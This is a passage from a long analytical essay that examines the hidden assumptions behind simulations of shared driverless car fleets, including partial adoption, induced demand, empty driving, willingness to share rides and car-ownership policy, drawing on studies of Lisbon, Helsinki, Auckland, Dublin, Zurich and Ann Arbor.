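Moving half the trips to the fleet removes only about a fifth of the cars if the city has a metro, and leaves the city with more cars than it has now if it doesn't. The researchers conclude that the transition will be hard to manage, and that a complete switch may be easier in places such as islands, campuses and business parks.

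The team evidently calculated the numbers of private cars by scaling today's totals by the share of trips, and took the numbers of shared cars from the simulation. In the half-adoption runs with a metro, private cars make 35% of all trips, against 48% in the baseline, because they take half of the fleet's 70%. Multiplying today's 203,000 private cars by 35/48 gives 148,021, almost exactly the number in the table. Without a metro the private share is 46%, and multiplying by 46/48 gives 194,542. The same fractions reproduce the report's numbers of private cars on the road at the peak and of private cars parked to within 0.2%.

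This explains why the results are so poor. Half adoption cuts the private share from 48% to only 35%, rather than the 24% expected if half of today's drivers stopped driving, because the scenario has no buses. The team abolished them, as in full adoption, and then randomly assigned half of all the remaining trips to private cars. Half of the former bus passengers therefore become drivers, whether or not they own a car or have a licence. Without a metro, half of the former metro passengers do too, and the private share hardly changes.

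The report mentions this condition, "the absence of bus services", in a sentence about parking near the end of the results, where it is easy to miss. The executive summary describes the same runs as 50% of "car travel" moving to the fleet, which gives readers no reason to think of bus passengers.

As a rough calculation, suppose the city keeps its metro and the fleet takes over half of today's car trips and all the bus passengers. Private cars then make 24% of trips and the fleet 46%. If the shared fleet grows in proportion to its trips, the total is about 115,000 cars, or 57% of the baseline instead of 78%, and the distance driven rises by about 19% instead of 30%. If the buses keep running and the fleet takes only the car trips, the total is about 109,000 cars, or 54%, and the distance that cars drive falls by about 14%, so the transition would reduce traffic from the start.

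Two other assumptions affect the same result. The first is the 48% itself, since another table in the report puts private cars at 36% of the city's trips. If 36% is right, a scenario that assigns 35% of trips to private cars removes hardly any of them, and the total comes to 104% of the baseline even in the most favourable run. The second is that the number of private cars falls in proportion to their trips, which makes the transition look better than it should if chance decides each trip separately. If half of all trips move to the fleet at random, a person who drives to work and back has only a one in four chance of both trips moving. Three out of four such people therefore still need their cars that day, but the scaling removes half of the cars. The scaling would be correct if some people switched completely and others not at all, which is more realistic because somebody who drives to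 work has to bring the car home.

The half-adoption figures contain errors in both directions, but the treatment of buses has the largest effect. It made the new technology look worse during a transition than it probably would be, while the boundary and the baseline made it look better at full adoption. A reader who expects every hidden assumption in a study to favour the product would have corrected for the treatment of buses in the wrong direction.

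In the later studies the same researchers modelled partial adoption differently, and the results improved.

| Study | Who still drives | Private and shared cars, share of today's | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, shared rides and metro | Half of trips not walked, cycled or made by metro, including bus passengers' | 78% | +30% over the day |
| 2016, city | 40% to 60% of today's car trips | 42% to 62% | −13% to −2% at the peak |
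| 2017, region | 51% of today's car trips | not given | −26.5% over the day |

Nobody moves from a bus to a private car in the 2016 and 2017 versions. Those versions also use minibuses, which are more efficient than the 2015 fleet and would have improved the results even without that change.

The 2016 version also has a hidden condition, which is that every owner keeps a car. It models a rule that lets owners drive in the city on one, two or three working days a week, so that 20%, 40% or 60% of car trips stay in private cars. The table accurately calls the result the "active fleet", since only a fifth of the cars are on the road on a given day if each owner drives one day in five. The same table reports that 77% of parking space becomes free in the one-day case, but it is hard to see where the cars would be parked on the other four days.

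The 2017 version has the most careful treatment of who joins. Viegas and Martinez ranked travellers by how readily they would switch, starting with people who now use taxis and buses. Replacing those trips, 26% of the region's total, with shared services cut the distance driven by only 2.6%, because almost nobody had given up a car. Adding people who walk more than 3 km and a large group of drivers, beginning with commuters who pay for parking, brought adoption to 52% of trips and the reduction to 26.5%. At 78% of trips, after nearly everyone except drivers with free parking had joined, the reduction reached 33%.

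## Trips held fixed: prices, new travel and empty driving

Every run of the 2015 Lisbon model starts from the same list of 1.2 million trips, whether people own cars or call them from a fleet. In reality, some people would travel more if a car picked them up at the door for a low fare, and others would avoid the fleet if it cost too much. Because the fixed list excludes both responses, the model can understate the traffic a fleet would cause and overstate how many of today's trips the fleet would carry.

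### Why modellers keep the list fixed

The main reason is a lack of data, since nobody has lived in a city served by a driverless fleet. *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (Harb, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports that some modellers had kept demand fixed, while others had guessed how much travellers would respond. Surveys help, but they ask people to imagine a situation far from anything they have experienced.

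Another reason to keep the list of trips fixed is computing time. With a fixed list, the program can go through the day once. If travellers respond to waiting times, the number of people who call a car depends on the waiting times, which in turn depend on the number of callers, so the program has to repeat the day until the two agree. In *Dynamic demand estimation for an AMoD system in Paris* (Hörl, Balac and Axhausen, 2019), each simulation took about five hours on a computing cluster with only a tenth of the population, and every fleet size and price needed a new simulation.

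A fixed list also makes the Lisbon fleets easier to compare. They all serve the same trips, so any difference in their results comes from the fleets and not from changes in travel demand.

But readers can easily mistake such a result for a finding about behaviour. In the same review, Harb and colleagues give a range of 4% to 90% for the extra distance that simulations predict from self-driving cars. The 90% comes from the Lisbon run with half adoption, no metro and no shared rides, and nobody in that run makes an additional trip.

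### What cheaper travel adds

In the toy village, induced demand came from Eva, who gave up her bicycle for a cheap shared car. It can also come from bus passengers and pedestrians who switch, from new trips, and from longer trips to more distant places. Economists measure the response with an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in distance travelled ÷ percentage change in cost per kilometre

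The cost should include the traveller's time and effort as well as the fare. An elasticity of −0.5 means that a 10% fall in cost raises the distance travelled by 5%.

Suppose the Lisbon fleet made travel 20% cheaper per kilometre. The table applies three possible elasticities to the headline scenario, shared rides with a metro, in which the distance driven rises by 6%. Neither the 20% nor the elasticities are estimates for Lisbon. The calculation assumes that new trips follow the same daily pattern as the old ones and fill the cars equally well.

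| Elasticity | Extra travel | Distance driven, compared with today | Shared cars needed | Share of 203,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the report's assumption) | 0% | +6% | 21,120 | 10.4% |
| −0.2 | 4% | +10% | 21,965 | 10.8% |
| −0.5 | 10% | +17% | 23,232 | 11.4% |
| −1 | 20% | +27% | 25,344 | 12.5% |

Induced demand barely affects the "9 out of 10" claim, because trips would have to nearly double before the fleet reached a fifth of the 203,000 cars. The traffic result is much more sensitive to it, because the 6% increase is small compared with any plausible amount of new travel. A city could remove most of its parked cars and still have noticeably busier roads.

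(The simple formula works for small changes. For large ones, modellers often multiply the distance by the ratio of new to old cost, raised to the power of the elasticity. If the cost halves and the elasticity is −0.5, the distance then rises by 41%, not 25%.)

Shared driverless cars may not make travel cheaper for everyone. A car owner has already paid for the car, so an extra trip costs little more than fuel and parking, while a fleet passenger pays a share of the whole vehicle's cost on every ride. Former owners might therefore travel less, especially since shared rides take longer than driving. Most of the new travel would probably come from people who now take the bus or cannot drive, and from drivers who dislike driving. Without fares, the model cannot show whether this new travel would outweigh the reduction among former owners.

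### Fleets that have to cover their costs

A model needs a price for travellers to respond to. Many modellers choose one themselves, and their choice largely determines how popular the service is. *Shared Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Service Design* (Vosooghi, Puchinger and colleagues, 2019), in its review of earlier simulations, describes a Singapore model with fares 40% below those of ordinary taxis and a Stuttgart model with a cost per mile 70% below that of private cars.

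Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, calculated the price instead. In the Paris study, Hörl and colleagues simulated electric taxis that carry one passenger at a time inside the city's ring road. The operator makes no profit, so the fare per kilometre equals the cost of running the fleet divided among the passengers. Every option open to a traveller has a score, u, which falls as the trip takes longer or costs more. The probability of choosing option i is

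P(i) = e^u(i) ÷ Σ e^u(j)

where the sum runs over all the options. This is a multinomial logit model, a standard tool for predicting choices. With the team's values, each extra euro on the fare lowers the odds of choosing the taxi over any given alternative by about 19%, and each extra minute of waiting lowers them by about 5%.

The team first sent every eligible trip to the fleet, as a fixed-demand study would, and got 2.3 million trips a day. When travellers could choose, the number never rose above about 1.4 million, even at the lowest of three fixed fares. With fares that covered costs, demand peaked at 1.2 million trips, a little over half the fixed-demand figure, with 25,000 taxis at €0.27 per kilometre. Smaller fleets meant longer waits and larger ones meant higher fares, so both carried fewer passengers.

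These numbers also rest on hidden assumptions. The team had no survey of how Parisians felt about driverless taxis, so it used the values for public transport. A minute in a taxi therefore counts against it only about a quarter as much as a minute of driving counts against a private car, which favours the taxi. But the private car starts with a bonus worth about twenty minutes of driving that the taxi lacks. Road speeds stay the same however many taxis there are, and everyone who now walks or cycles continues to do so. Above all, the simulated Parisians can change how they travel but not how often or where. The model therefore corrects the overestimate of how many trips would move to the fleet, but leaves out new trips.

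The most complete study of this kind is *Simulation of price, customer behaviour and system impact* (2021), in which Hörl, Becker and Axhausen took the travel patterns, costs and preferences all from the Zurich area. They combined a detailed analysis of the cost of transport services in Switzerland, a survey about driverless services, and an agent-based simulation of the city. They ran these parts in turn until costs, waiting times and demand were consistent with one another, and repeated this for several fleet sizes.

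Demand peaked at about 150,000 requests a day with 4,000 single-passenger taxis. Passengers waited about four minutes on average and paid 0.75 Swiss francs per kilometre. The distance driven in the city rose by up to 100%, because people switched to the taxis from other ways of travelling. The researchers conclude that the service would benefit its users but have a "largely negative" effect on the transport system, and they discuss how the authorities might regulate it.

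The fare depends on how busy the taxis are. In this simulation each car handles about 37 requests a day, and in Balac, Hörl and Axhausen (2021), in *Dynamic Demand Estimation for Single-Ride AMoD and Fleet Size Optimization*, the figures are 35 for Zurich and 48 for Paris. If the Zurich cars managed only 29, like New York's taxis, and all the costs were costs per car, the fare would have to rise by almost 30%, and some passengers would leave. (Some costs depend on distance, so the true increase would be smaller.)

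An earlier version of the Zurich work found a different best fleet. *Driverless vehicles may lead to traffic congestion in cities*, an ETH Zurich article (Schlaefli, 2019), puts it at about 3,000 taxis charging 0.56 francs per kilometre, roughly what a private car cost to run, compared with 2.73 francs for an ordinary taxi. The survey behind the simulation asked 359 people about waiting times and prices, although *Automated taxis expected to increase vehicles miles traveled* (2020), a US Department of Transportation summary of a working paper on the simulation, gives the number as 343. Either sample is small for predicting a city's choices. When the team also let households buy their own driverless cars, these added as much as 250,000 km of driving a day. In the article Axhausen, who led the work, says that previous simulations "mostly assumed ideal conditions".

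A Zurich study by the same group, *Fleet sizing for pooled automated vehicle fleets* (Balac, Hörl and Axhausen, 2020), held trips fixed. The fleet had to serve every present-day car trip in the afternoon peak, and an algorithm given all the trips in advance calculated the smallest possible fleet.

| Zurich study | Trips served | Passengers | Fleet | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balac and colleagues, 2020 | All of today's car trips | Pooled, up to ten per vehicle | 3.7% of today's cars at best, or about 6,000 | Down nearly 10% at best |
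| Balac and colleagues, 2020 | All of today's car trips | One at a time | 9,018 at best | Up 17% |
| Hörl, Becker and Axhausen, 2021 | Whichever trips people choose to make by taxi | One at a time | 4,000 | Up to +100% |

The second and third rows both have single-passenger cars, yet the increase in distance is about six times as large in the third. The comparison is rough because the second row covers about two hours of the afternoon and the third a whole day, but most of the gap must come from who can use the fleet. In the 2020 model, only people who already travel by car can use the taxis, so moving them to taxis adds little except empty driving. When tram passengers, cyclists and pedestrians can choose the taxi too, each one who does adds a new car trip.

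### A chauffeur for a week

None of these models can show how much more people would travel if they no longer had to drive. To observe this without a driverless car, Harb, Xiao and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for 60 hours in one week. The chauffeur drove the household's own car and could run errands alone, as a self-driving car might. The researchers tracked the participants' travel that week, the week before and the week after.

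Vehicle miles rose by 83%, from 3,344 in an average normal week to 6,118 in the chauffeur week. One retired woman's miles rose from 117 to 516. She first attributed this to novelty, but then said she had been wanting to make some of the longer trips for a while and had not wanted to drive herself. Trips after 6 p.m. rose by 88%. The chauffeur was alone in the car for 582 miles, or 21% of the increase.

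The team then repeated the experiment on a larger scale around Sacramento, as reported in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022). They gave 43 households a chauffeur for 60 hours a week, 34 of them for one week and nine for two. The households' vehicle miles rose by 60% on average. Public transport trips fell by 70%, ride-hailing trips by 55% and cycling trips by 38%. The households that had driven least increased their distance most, by 137%.

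Over half of the added miles came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car, for example to run an errand or to take the car home and avoid a parking fee. At least 30 of the 160 miles now driven for every 100 before, or 19%, were therefore empty driving, and driving with passengers rose by less than 30%.

These figures do not transfer directly to a shared fleet, because the experiment imitated a household-owned car. A fleet passenger has no reason to send a car home empty and pays for each kilometre, whereas these households paid only their own car's running costs and had the driver for free. The increase in driving with passengers is therefore more relevant, and is probably an upper limit for people with similar habits. If the Lisbon fleet's passengers travelled 30% further, the extra distance in the headline scenario would rise from 6% to 38%.

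The experiment has biases in both directions. It lasted only a week, and people may use a free chauffeur simply because they have one. But some participants in the pilot felt guilty about sending a person out with their laundry, and participants had to plan the 60 hours in advance, both of which probably reduced travel. Five participants agreed that the pilot closely replicated life with a self-driving car, and six disagreed. The participants' extra driving also didn't cause congestion, which would discourage some of the new trips if a whole city drove 60% more.

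### What ride-hailing did to traffic in San Francisco

Ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft provide evidence from large-scale operations that charge fares. Like a single-passenger driverless fleet, they let people call a car with a phone, and the car drives empty between customers. The companies expected to reduce congestion. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019) tested this in San Francisco in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, using observed travel times and data they collected from two companies' software interfaces.

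The time vehicles lost to weekday delays in San Francisco rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016. Erhardt and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by 22% without ride-hailing, which therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. *TNCs and Congestion* (2018), a report by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), where some of the team worked, attributes 51% of the added delay and 47% of the added vehicle miles to ride-hailing. It attributes most of the rest to growth in jobs and population.

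The delays were measured, but the 22% comes from a model in which San Francisco grew as it did but without ride-hailing, so it too is a conditional result. Still, both estimates have the same sign, the opposite of what the companies promised. The evidence applies less well to a fleet of shared rides that replaces private cars altogether, because ride-hailing added to existing traffic. It is most relevant to the transition, when a new fleet shares the streets with private cars and also takes passengers from buses.

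### Kilometres without a passenger

Part of the traffic from any taxi service comes from empty driving. If a fraction e of the fleet's distance is empty, then

total distance = distance with passengers ÷ (1 − e)

so an empty share of 10% adds 11% to the distance, and a share of 50% doubles it. Simulations give very different values for e. de Souza, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2020), in *A Repositioning Method for Shared Autonomous Vehicles Operation*, compared several of them with their own model of Bloomington, Illinois, and with a measurement of ride-hailing.

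| Service | Empty share | Added to the distance with passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, simulations | 6–15% | 6–18% |
| Berlin, simulation | 17% (of driving time) | about 20% |
| Bloomington, simulation, cars wait where they are | 28–30% | 40–42% |
| Bloomington, simulation, cars reposition | 43–44% | 75–79% |
| Uber and Lyft, measured | 40.8% | 69% |

The two Bloomington rows differ only in how the dispatcher handles idle cars. In the first, idle cars stay where they are, while in the second, the dispatcher sends them every five minutes from places with too many to places with too few. Moving them shortened the average wait by about a fifth, and with the smallest fleet it raised the share of peak requests served from 81% to 93%. It also increased the fleet's total distance by 25% to 31%, partly because the cars served more people. If a model produces both short waits and little empty driving,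 its rule for moving idle cars may therefore be worth checking.

Empty driving could cancel the benefit of shared rides. The cars in the Lisbon headline scenario carry about 2.2 people at a time. If 40.8% of their distance were empty, they would drive 0.77 km for each kilometre a passenger travels, compared with 0.83 km for a private car carrying 1.2 people. Detours averaging 8% would remove that advantage.

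The measured 40.8% may be too high for a driverless fleet. Human drivers drive empty from home at the start of a shift and back at the end, although driverless cars also have to travel to and from a depot. Ride-hailing drivers choose where to wait, whereas a central dispatcher could keep driverless cars from crowding into the same places.

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. The leading company, Waymo, operates in Atlanta, Austin, San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Miami. *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, reports that it provides over 400,000 trips a week. That is about 57,000 trips a day across six cities, or 7% of the 840,000 daily requests that the Lisbon model sends to its fleet in a single city. Waymo's daily total is almost the same as the number of shared-car trips in Fagnant and Kockelman's simulation, where only 3.5% of all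 trips moved to shared cars.

The number of trips alone does not show how heavily each car is used. Waymo would match the 37 requests per car in the Zurich simulation if it carried its passengers with about 1,500 cars, and would match New York's taxis with about 2,000. If its fleet is larger, each car makes fewer trips than the models assume. Checking the simulated empty driving also requires the distance that the cars cover with and without passengers.

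Even complete data from such a service would be an imperfect test of a citywide fleet, because cars in a small fleet have to drive farther to reach their passengers. If idle cars are scattered at random with a density of ρ per square kilometre, the nearest one is on average 1 ÷ (2√ρ) km away in a straight line. With 100 idle cars in Lisbon's 85 square kilometres, that is about 460 metres, and with 1,000 it is about 150 metres. The empty drive to each pickup should therefore get shorter as a service grows, so today's robotaxis may make shared driverless fleets look worse than they would be at city scale.

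Other differences make a small service look better than a large one would. An operator can start in the districts with the most demand and leave out the suburbs. Its passengers can take their own car or a train when the wait is too long, so it does not have to carry every commuter into the centre in the morning rush and bring the cars back empty. A few thousand cars barely affect the speed of traffic. A company that wants to grow may also charge less than its costs, which makes its passenger numbers a poor guide to demand at a fare like Zurich's 0.75 francs, which has to cover the cost of the whole fleet.

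## Whether people would share rides and give up their cars

The Lisbon model also sets in advance how people respond to the fleet. In the headline scenario, they ride with strangers whenever the dispatcher finds a match, and nobody has a private car any more. Sharing rides and giving up a car are separate decisions. Someone might share taxis but keep a car for weekends, or sell the car and insist on riding alone.

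The decisions to share rides and to give up a car affect different results. The table uses the Lisbon runs with a metro, in which the fleet carries every trip now made by car or bus. The researchers did not simulate the case shown in the column for owners who keep their cars, where people use the fleet for every trip inside the city and leave their own cars parked.

| | Cars if owners give theirs up | Cars if owners keep theirs | Distance driven |
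|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers share rides | 21,120 (−90%) | 224,120 (+10%) | +6% |
| Passengers ride alone | 34,082 (−83%) | 237,082 (+17%) | +44% |

The number of cars depends almost entirely on whether owners give theirs up, and the amount of traffic depends mostly on whether passengers share.

Two simulations of Stockholm show the same pattern. *Effects of driverless vehicles* (Pernestål and Kristoffersson 2019), a review of 26 simulations, reports that both replaced all private car trips, about 272,000 a day, with driverless taxis. When each taxi carried one party at a time, it replaced 12 cars, and the total distance driven rose by 24%. With shared rides, each taxi replaced 20 cars and the total distance fell by 24%, but passengers waited 8.4 minutes. Either fleet would remove more than nine in ten cars if the owners gave them up.

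Few modellers let travellers choose whether to use driverless vehicles. Of the eleven studies in the review that cover the smallest areas, nine fixed in advance which trips would switch to them, usually all trips of a certain type.

### Riding with strangers

After the Lisbon studies, the International Transport Forum applied its model to other cities and this time surveyed residents. The results appear in *Shared Mobility Simulations for Helsinki* (2017), *Shared Mobility Simulations for Auckland* (2017) and *Shared Mobility Simulations for Dublin* (2018). In each city, a small group of residents heard a presentation about Shared Taxis and Taxi-Buses, discussed them, and then filled in an online survey. The main part of the survey asked them to choose between a car, public transport, walking or cycling, and a shared service for an imaginary trip with given times and prices. In Auckland and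 Dublin, about a hundred people who had not attended the meeting answered the same survey.

Most participants did not mind riding with strangers, but they preferred to ride with several. No car user in the Helsinki group wanted to travel with exactly one other passenger, and most preferred seven or more. People in all three cities gave similar reasons. They would feel less pressure to make conversation in a fuller vehicle, and they expected the fare to be lower. This preference is a problem for the 2015 Lisbon result, because the cars carried an average of 2.2 people, so a passenger would often ride with just one stranger.

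The surveys also suggest that a modest discount could persuade people to share. The researchers fitted a choice model like the one for Paris to the answers, then converted each feature of a trip into money by dividing its weight by the weight of the fare. In Auckland, riding alone in a Shared Taxi was worth 1.18 New Zealand dollars a trip, and avoiding each minute of detour was worth about 0.22 dollars. A shared ride with a five-minute detour would have to be about 2.30 dollars cheaper than a direct ride alone. The same calculation for Dublin gives about €1.30. The weights for riding alone are statistically weak in both cities, and the answers are about hypothetical trips, not actual shared rides.

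Results were less favourable when Hörl let simulated travellers choose between driverless taxis, cars, buses and walking, in a 2017 study of an artificial city of 84,000 people that Pernestål and Kristoffersson include in their review. Taxis that carried one party at a time attracted 46% of trips. Pooled taxis attracted 37%, although they cost about half as much per kilometre. The distance driven rose by about 30% in both cases.

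Willingness to share can also collapse. Uber and Lyft stopped offering pooled rides in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. If the Lisbon fleet had to stop pooling rides too, it would need about 60% more cars, unless people also travelled much less, as they did that spring. People who had given up their cars could not drive themselves instead.

### Ann Arbor with and without private cars

*Multiagent Spatial Simulation of Autonomous Taxis for Urban Commute* (Lu, Taiebat and colleagues, 2018) calculates a taxi fleet for Ann Arbor, both for people who have to use it and for people who can still drive. It models the 20,000 people who live in the city and drive alone to work there. Each has a home, a workplace, an income and a personal limit on waiting, between one and five minutes. Those with lower incomes are more willing to share. A taxi has four seats and can combine two trips if the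 route is at most 20% longer than either direct journey. Unlike in the Lisbon model, cars slow down as the roads fill.

When every commuter has to use the taxis, 4,000 taxis are enough, a fifth of the number of cars they drive today, and the average wait is 2.74 minutes. In the other version, commuters take the closest taxi if it can reach them within their personal time limit and otherwise drive their own car. The city then needs 2,539 taxis and 10,555 private cars, a total of 13,094 vehicles, which is a cut of 35% instead of 80%. Each taxi replaces 3.7 cars, since 9,445 commuters use the 2,539 taxis, compared with five when nobody can drive.

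Lu and colleagues' rule for how commuters travel favors the taxis. Everyone tries a taxi first and drives only if the taxi would come too late. The team assumed that a taxi costs $1 per mile and a private car $1.40, and that time in a taxi is less than a third as burdensome as time spent driving. It used these figures to compare the cost of the two systems, not to decide who drives. No commuter in the model keeps driving out of habit or because the car has a child seat.

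The count of 10,555 private cars includes only the cars that people use, so it also assumes that nobody keeps a car they don't use. Yet any commuter can switch to a private car when no taxi is near, which requires owning one. If all 20,000 commuters kept their cars for such mornings, Ann Arbor would have 22,539 vehicles including taxis, 13% more than now. The real number of private cars would probably lie between 10,555 and 20,000, since people who found that a taxi always came in time might eventually sell theirs.

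The simulation also shows that passengers' willingness to share does not ensure that rides are shared. The taxis in the 4,000-car fleet carried an average of 1.3 people, and the distance driven rose by 33.6%, partly because the trips were spread thinly. Two commutes a day for 20,000 people in 44 square miles come to about 350 trips per square kilometre, compared with nearly 10,000 for the Lisbon fleet.

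### What car owners said

The Forum's surveys asked people directly whether they would sell a car if the shared services were available on a large scale. The table also gives their choices between means of transport, which for Auckland and Dublin cover only the people who did not attend the meeting. The present share of trips made by car comes from slides by Francisco Furtado, one of the Forum's researchers.

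| City | People surveyed | Car's share of trips today | Chose the car | Chose a shared service | Would sell a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 20 | 41% | 11% | 63% | 3 of 11 owners |
| Auckland | 113 | 87% | 58% | 23% | at most 30% |
| Dublin | 115 | 65% | 28% | 23% | about 25% |

The Helsinki answers are the most favourable and the least reliable. The region's public transport agency recruited the 20 participants through its social media. All of them already used public transport at least a few times a month, and only four described themselves as mainly car users. Three of the eleven car owners (27%) said they would sell their cars, but only if the services covered the whole metropolitan area. Even if the eleven had been a random sample, the true share could lie between about 6% and 61%. The researchers concluded that ownership would fall "only to some extent".

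Another reason for caution is that the respondents chose the car less often than people in their cities do. Among the choices that did not go to a shared service, the car's share is 30% in Helsinki, 75% in Auckland and 36% in Dublin, well below its share of real trips. The imaginary trips may not have resembled everyday ones, and some people who would normally drive chose the shared service. But the gap could also mean that people overstate their willingness to leave the car at home when the trip is hypothetical.

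In Auckland, people who attended the meeting chose shared services in 30% of cases, compared with 23% for those who did not attend, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for other characteristics. They concluded that information campaigns would help. That may be right, but the survey can't show whether attendees chose sharing more often because they understood the service better or because they had just spent an evening with its advocates. In Dublin, the meeting had no significant effect on people's choices.

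A media release and news reports soon turned the answers about choices into claims about people. The 23% in Auckland is a share of imaginary trips, but the International Transport Forum's media release, *Shared mobility Auckland could halve vehicle CO2 emissions*, reported it as the share of respondents who would likely switch. Motor Finance Online reported that 63% of respondents in Helsinki would use shared services for all of their trips. In Dublin, the researchers estimated that about 20% of car users would consider switching to the services, but TransportXtra's headline was *A fifth of Dubliners would give up their cars, ITF finds*.

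### Why a cheap fare may not sell a car

An owner who keeps the car saves little more than fuel by leaving it at home, and the Auckland study contains the figures to show how this affects the choice. A car that covers 60 km a day costs about 10 New Zealand dollars a day in fuel and another 10 in purchase price, insurance and maintenance. The researchers spread the second 10 over three trips a day. They set the fare of a Shared Taxi at 75% of the full cost of the same trip by car, with a minimum of four dollars, and the fare of a Taxi-Bus at 50%. For a trip of 20 km, the costs are:

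- private car, full cost: 6.67 dollars
- private car, fuel only: 3.33 dollars
- Shared Taxi: 5.00 dollars
- Taxi-Bus: 3.33 dollars

Someone without a car, who is deciding whether to buy one, saves 1.67 dollars on every such trip by using the Shared Taxi. Someone who has a car and means to keep it loses 1.67 dollars. Even the Taxi-Bus only matches the price of the fuel, and passengers have to book ahead and walk to the stop. (Parking fees and tolls would shift the comparison towards the shared services.)

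The same fare can therefore support two stable situations. If people have sold their cars, the fleet is cheaper and they have little reason to buy another car. If they have kept their cars, driving is cheaper, and they use the fleet for trips where parking is difficult or they want to drink. A model that starts with no private cars begins in the first situation, unlike a real city, where people still have their cars. *Regulating Robotaxis* makes a similar point about people with low incomes, for whom an old used car may for a while be cheaper than traveling the same amount by robotaxi.

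This calculation wrongly treats the decision as purely financial. In Auckland, 70% of respondents preferred to keep their car even with shared services available, and a quarter had three or more cars in the household. In the discussions in Auckland and Dublin, almost everyone wanted to keep a car for particular trips, even people who found the shared services convenient. Households with several cars may be the easiest place to start, since they could sell one and still have a car.

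### How many people switch, and who

The surveys had a limited influence on the simulations. In the Helsinki study, the survey determined which car trips moved to shared services, but the researchers chose how many. For each car trip, they divided the probability that the traveller would choose a shared service by the probability of choosing the car. They then ranked the trips by this ratio and moved the top 20% or 50%. They set the minimum at 20% because their earlier work had found that smaller shares made no significant difference.

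| Share of Helsinki's car trips that switch | Distance driven, buses kept | Distance driven, buses replaced too |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −33% | −23% |
| 50% | −12% | 0% |
| 20% | −4% | +8% |

If half of car trips switch to shared services while the buses keep running, the benefit is about a third of that from a full switch. If a fifth switch, it is about an eighth, because a smaller pool of passengers is harder to match. If the shared services also replace the buses, switching 20% of car trips makes traffic worse. A full switch needs about 20,000 shared vehicles, equal to 4% of the region's 500,000 private cars. If 20% of car trips switch and 27% of owners sell their cars, the region has about 4,000 shared vehicles and 365,000 private cars, a reduction of about 26% in the total. Even this smaller reduction assumes that the owners who sell are people whose trips the shared fleet now serves.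 Switching trips one by one, as in Lisbon's half-adoption runs, does not ensure that.

Asking residents did change one important result. When shared vehicles replaced all car and bus trips, the distance driven fell by 23% in Helsinki, compared with 48% in the Lisbon metropolitan area. The researchers attribute part of this gap to Helsinki having fuller buses and a smaller share of trips by car or bus. But the Lisbon model also used fixed rules to decide who took a minibus, and these put 38% of all trips into Taxi-Buses. The Helsinki model used residents' preferences instead, which put only 19% of trips into Taxi-Buses and more into the smaller Shared Taxis. The researchers consider the newer method more realistic.

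The results for Dublin are more favourable. If all car trips moved to shared vehicles, 2% of the present number of private vehicles would be enough, and the distance driven would fall by 38%. With 20% of car trips replaced, the reported fall is still 23%. This is surprisingly large, because removing a fifth of car trips would cut the distance by about a fifth if they were of average length, and the shared vehicles would add some distance back. The trips that moved must therefore have been longer than average, or changes to the bus services must have contributed.

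Longer trips come mostly from the suburbs, and the survey results differ on how willing suburban residents are to use shared services. In Helsinki they seemed keener than other people, though the difference was not statistically significant. In Auckland the odds that they would choose a shared service were about 60% lower, a significant difference. The Auckland report's summary nevertheless lists people who live far from the centre among the likely early adopters. If the Auckland estimate is right, a model that assumes suburban residents switch first will overstate the benefit of shared services.

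*Exploring the impact of shared mobility services on CO2* (2021) also based the adoption share on people's preferences, using a survey from several cities to estimate how people would travel in 247 cities in 29 OECD countries up to 2050. Shared services cut emissions from passenger transport by 6.3% on average, but the effect varied widely between cities. The services did poorly in places that depend on cars, where they cost more to provide and people like them less. The average cut is far below the 34% in Helsinki when every car trip switches, although an average over many cities is not directly comparable with the result for a single city.

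### Making sharing normal by policy

A defender of the fleet models can reply that present preferences are irrelevant because governments can change the conditions behind them. People will keep their cars in a city with free parking and uncrowded roads, but governments can charge for road space, charge vehicles with several passengers less, remove parking or close streets to private cars. Most people accepted paid parking and smoke-free restaurants after some grumbling, and they might come to accept shared cars too.

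For ride sharing, the reply is fairly convincing. If the Auckland and Dublin estimates are even roughly right, a charge of two or three dollars on riding alone would make sharing cheaper for a typical passenger. Getting people to give up their cars is harder. The Helsinki study tested a ban on private cars inside the first ring road, which affected 54% of the region's car trips and cut the distance driven by 15%. That was a larger cut than when half of all car trips switched to shared vehicles, and it required only about 5,200 shared vehicles instead of about 10,200, because the ban brought many passengers together at a few transfer points where the dispatcher could fill minibuses. But commuters from outside still drove to the ring road and needed about 35,000 parking spaces there, so even this ban would leave many people with a car.

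The International Transport Forum's researchers also warn that if a car-free zone in Dublin were small, vehicles could be poorly filled, fares could rise and the park-and-ride stations on its edge could become congested.

*Regulating Robotaxis* argues that distance taxes and congestion charges may become politically possible for robotaxis before they do for anyone else. About 92% of American households have a motor vehicle, so charges on private driving meet resistance from nearly everyone. A few robotaxi companies are easier to regulate than millions of drivers, and they are better able to comply with complicated rules. But a tax on robotaxis alone works against the nine-in-ten result because it makes private cars cheaper by comparison, and the article warns against rules that push riders towards other ways of travelling. A charge that falls as more passengers share the vehicle would encourage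 pooling, but it would do little to persuade owners to sell their cars unless it applied to those cars too.

A defender who relies on policy is making a different claim, that a shared fleet could replace most cars if a government makes private driving expensive or impossible. Replacement is then no more likely than the policy, apart from the chance that it happens anyway. Suppose a city has a 15% chance of banning private cars, and shared cars have an 80% chance of replacing nine in ten of them after a ban and a 1% chance without one. The probability of replacement is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.01, or about 13%, and almost all of it comes from the ban.

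Some simulations assume a ban on private cars. In a study of central Singapore that Pernestål and Kristoffersson review, 2,400 shared taxis serve an area where the modellers allow no private cars. The 2016 follow-up study of Lisbon also removed private cars from the city in its main scenario. Such models can help a council that is considering a ban judge whether a fleet of manageable size could carry everyone afterwards, but they don't show whether voters would accept the ban. In its Auckland study, the International Transport Forum writes that the shift needs the acceptance of car users "as buyers and as voters". Jari Kauppila, who supervised the study, told Cities Today that many car users would neither replace their car trips nor own fewer cars.

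## What agreement between simulations showed, and how to test an assumption

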